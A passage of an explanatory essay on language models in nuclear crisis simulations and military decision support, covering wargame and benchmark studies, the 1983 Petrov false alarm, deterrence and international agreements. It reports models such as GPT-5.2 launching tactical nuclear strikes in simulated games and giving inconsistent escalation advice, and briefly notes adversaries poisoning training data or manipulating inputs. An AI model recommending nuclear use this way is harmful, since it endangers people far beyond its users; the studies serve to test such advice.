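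GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17 percent of the games without one. The deadline was a known last turn, after which the side that was behind would lose, so a player who was behind had little to lose by gambling. The models had just as much time for each move as in the other games, so the results don't show what happens when people have less time to think. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different stories, which means he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

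The scenarios also encouraged risk-taking. The players' briefings described one leader as unpredictable, and some included the line "this opportunity may not come again". A cautious adviser might give different advice to a government that only wanted the crisis to end.

### The same model in different tests

Newer work comes closer to decision support by asking models to recommend an action to someone else. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

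Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers on escalation. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random choices would have been nuclear 40 percent of the time.

The models' inconsistency is a bigger problem for a headquarters. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

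Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the US (10 percent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. But intelligence staff might also use a model to predict what an opponent will do, and a model that overstates North Korea's aggression would make the misreading in the launcher example more likely.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that a model's advice can depend on the language it is used in. He asked nine models to advise one side in a simplified board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. When the advised side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Allies using the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice.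 Other models launched almost every time in any language.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three projects, with strikingly different results:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear weapons used |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power against a nuclear rival | In 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a known last turn | In every game |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a side that is expected to win and faces no retaliation | In 100% of runs |
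| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | In under 2% of answers |

These figures depend more on the set-up than on the model, so it makes little sense to treat any one of them as GPT-5.2's true tendency to use nuclear weapons. Suppliers have also released newer models since, and a headquarters would add its own instructions and documents.

Another gap is that none of these experiments gave a commander a model's advice. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the experts and models played separately. Kahn and colleagues' cadets did receive advice, but it was about the identity of an aircraft, which they could check for themselves. Nobody can check in the same way whether an opponent is bluffing. A useful experiment would compare expert teams that receive a model's advice in a crisis with teams that don't. An article on wargaming in War on the Rocks likewise argues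 that researchers should calibrate AI players before drawing conclusions from them.

For now, simulated play is more useful for learning how to test advice than for predicting wars. The inconsistent answers give a headquarters another reason to ask each question more than once. It should also watch for advice that is harmful but not disastrous. A leader who would reject a nuclear strike at once might still get used to seeing nuclear threats among the options, and Jensen and colleagues fear this could make such threats seem more normal.

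### How AI could calm a crisis

Most of this research is about dangers, and CSIS observes that researchers have written less about how AI might help countries bargain. There are good reasons to think better information would prevent some wars.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 supports both sides of the argument. Just after midnight on 26 September, Soviet computers analysing satellite data reported an American missile launch, and soon reported four more (World Economic Forum, 2018). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He decided that it wasn't, partly because he thought the US was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and partly because ground radars showed nothing. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds.

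People usually tell this story to show why a human should be in charge, and it does show that, because Petrov used knowledge about American strategy that the computer didn't have. But the computer also caused the alarm, and software that checked the satellite data against radar before sounding the siren might have prevented it. If two independent systems each produced one ten-minute false alarm a year, the alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years.

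However, the systems would have to be independent, and an opponent may try to fool both. Many of the experts RAND consulted on AI and nuclear war worried that an adversary could hack even a very capable AI, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs. Petrov also had reason to distrust his system because he knew it was new. Automation bias would be a greater danger with a system that hadn't given a false alarm in 20 years.

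Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If officers need 12 minutes to confirm a launch and software reduces that to four, the leader gains eight minutes to consult advisers or call the other government. The benefit disappears if the military uses those minutes to respond sooner. A government could adopt procedures in peacetime that reserve the saved time for the leader.

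Countries are also calmer when they're confident their forces would survive a first strike. According to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a summary of RAND research, the certainty of devastating retaliation kept an uneasy peace during the Cold War because it gave neither side much reason to escalate. AI could strengthen that confidence by helping a country spot an attack early or keep its communications working. But AI could also weaken it, because the software that finds a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood could also search for launchers that carry nuclear missiles.

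Even very good software would be unlikely to find all of a country's nuclear launchers. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding each of 100 launchers would miss five on average and have only a 0.6 percent chance of finding every one. Five nuclear missiles are enough to deter almost anyone. But the country with the launchers doesn't know how good the software is. If it fears that the attacker can find them all, it may fire them before it loses them. RAND makes the same point about capabilities that rivals believe in "whether they exist or not". Boasting about AI targeting could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if the software doesn't work.

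### What governments have agreed

| Restraint | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover decision support? | Can a rival check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised it in some form | Mostly just the final decision | No |
| Declarations on military AI | Voluntary, with major powers missing | Yes | No |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Not binding | Yes, in general terms | No |
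| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Regulations planned by 2028 | No | Not settled |
| Hotlines and rules for encounters | In place between some rivals | Indirectly | Partly, by watching what forces do |
| Sharing reports of incidents | Mostly a proposal | It could | Partly |

The best-known promise came in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan as nuclear powers that have said something similar. Their list does not include the other two nuclear powers, Israel and North Korea.

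This promise is worth having, but it doesn't address the danger in the North and South example, where people made every decision. A president who ordered a launch because software had misidentified an exercise as an attack would still be keeping the promise. Britain, France and the US had made a stronger commitment in 2022, to keep human control over the steps that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The other nuclear powers could adopt that wording without giving up much.

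General declarations on military AI cover more of decision support. More than 50 countries, but not China or Russia, have endorsed a declaration the US launched in 2023 that calls for testing, training and human responsibility. At an international summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a new set of principles, and the US and China did not. These texts are voluntary, and none gives outsiders a way to inspect a system.

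The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole in December 2024. A year later it adopted another on AI in nuclear command and control, which several nuclear-armed states opposed. Neither resolution is binding. Talks on autonomous weapons began much earlier and have broad support. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states backed one resolution. The latest round of talks ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russia's opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A treaty limited to weapons that choose targets by themselves would not cover Maven.

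Agreement is difficult even on less sensitive subjects. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a draft on non-military AI passed on 25 November by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The US and the European Union objected.

Verification is the hardest part of any agreement on decision support. Satellite images that reveal missile silos can't show which model runs in a headquarters or whether an officer spent three seconds or three minutes on a recommendation. A government could also show inspectors one version of its software and use another the next day. Rules about what forces do are easier to check. If two countries agree to keep bombers a certain distance from a border, each can see whether the other complies, whatever software recommended the flight.

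Some rules of this kind exist, but they are out of date. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, organised a wargame to examine encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft, Breaking Defense reports. He found that agreements between Washington and Beijing explicitly cover only craft with crews. The law of the sea requires ships to keep a lookout at all times, which an uncrewed ship can't do in the usual sense. Updating these rules would be a modest, practical step, because an encounter at sea is a likely way for a crisis to begin.

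Hotlines address the missing hour in the example more directly, since they let one side ask what the other is doing. They work only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the American defense secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. It would also help if both sides agreed on a message to say that a system has malfunctioned or that a movement is defensive. The receiver might suspect a trick, so the sender would have to back up the message with a visible action, such as returning aircraft to base.

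Sharing incident reports could help before a crisis starts. If one country discovered that its software misclassified a certain kind of exercise as an attack, telling its rival would allow both to avoid the mistake. But the report might also reveal how to fool the software, and the Pentagon hasn't even published its investigation of the Minab strike. Allies could start by exchanging reports without the technical details an enemy could use.

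A country can also protect itself without waiting for an agreement. It can train its models on data from past crises, mark which enemy moves came after its own, and require officers to contact the other side before they approve a step that would shorten the time for a reply. A country that misreads its opponent less often is safer even if the opponent does nothing in return.
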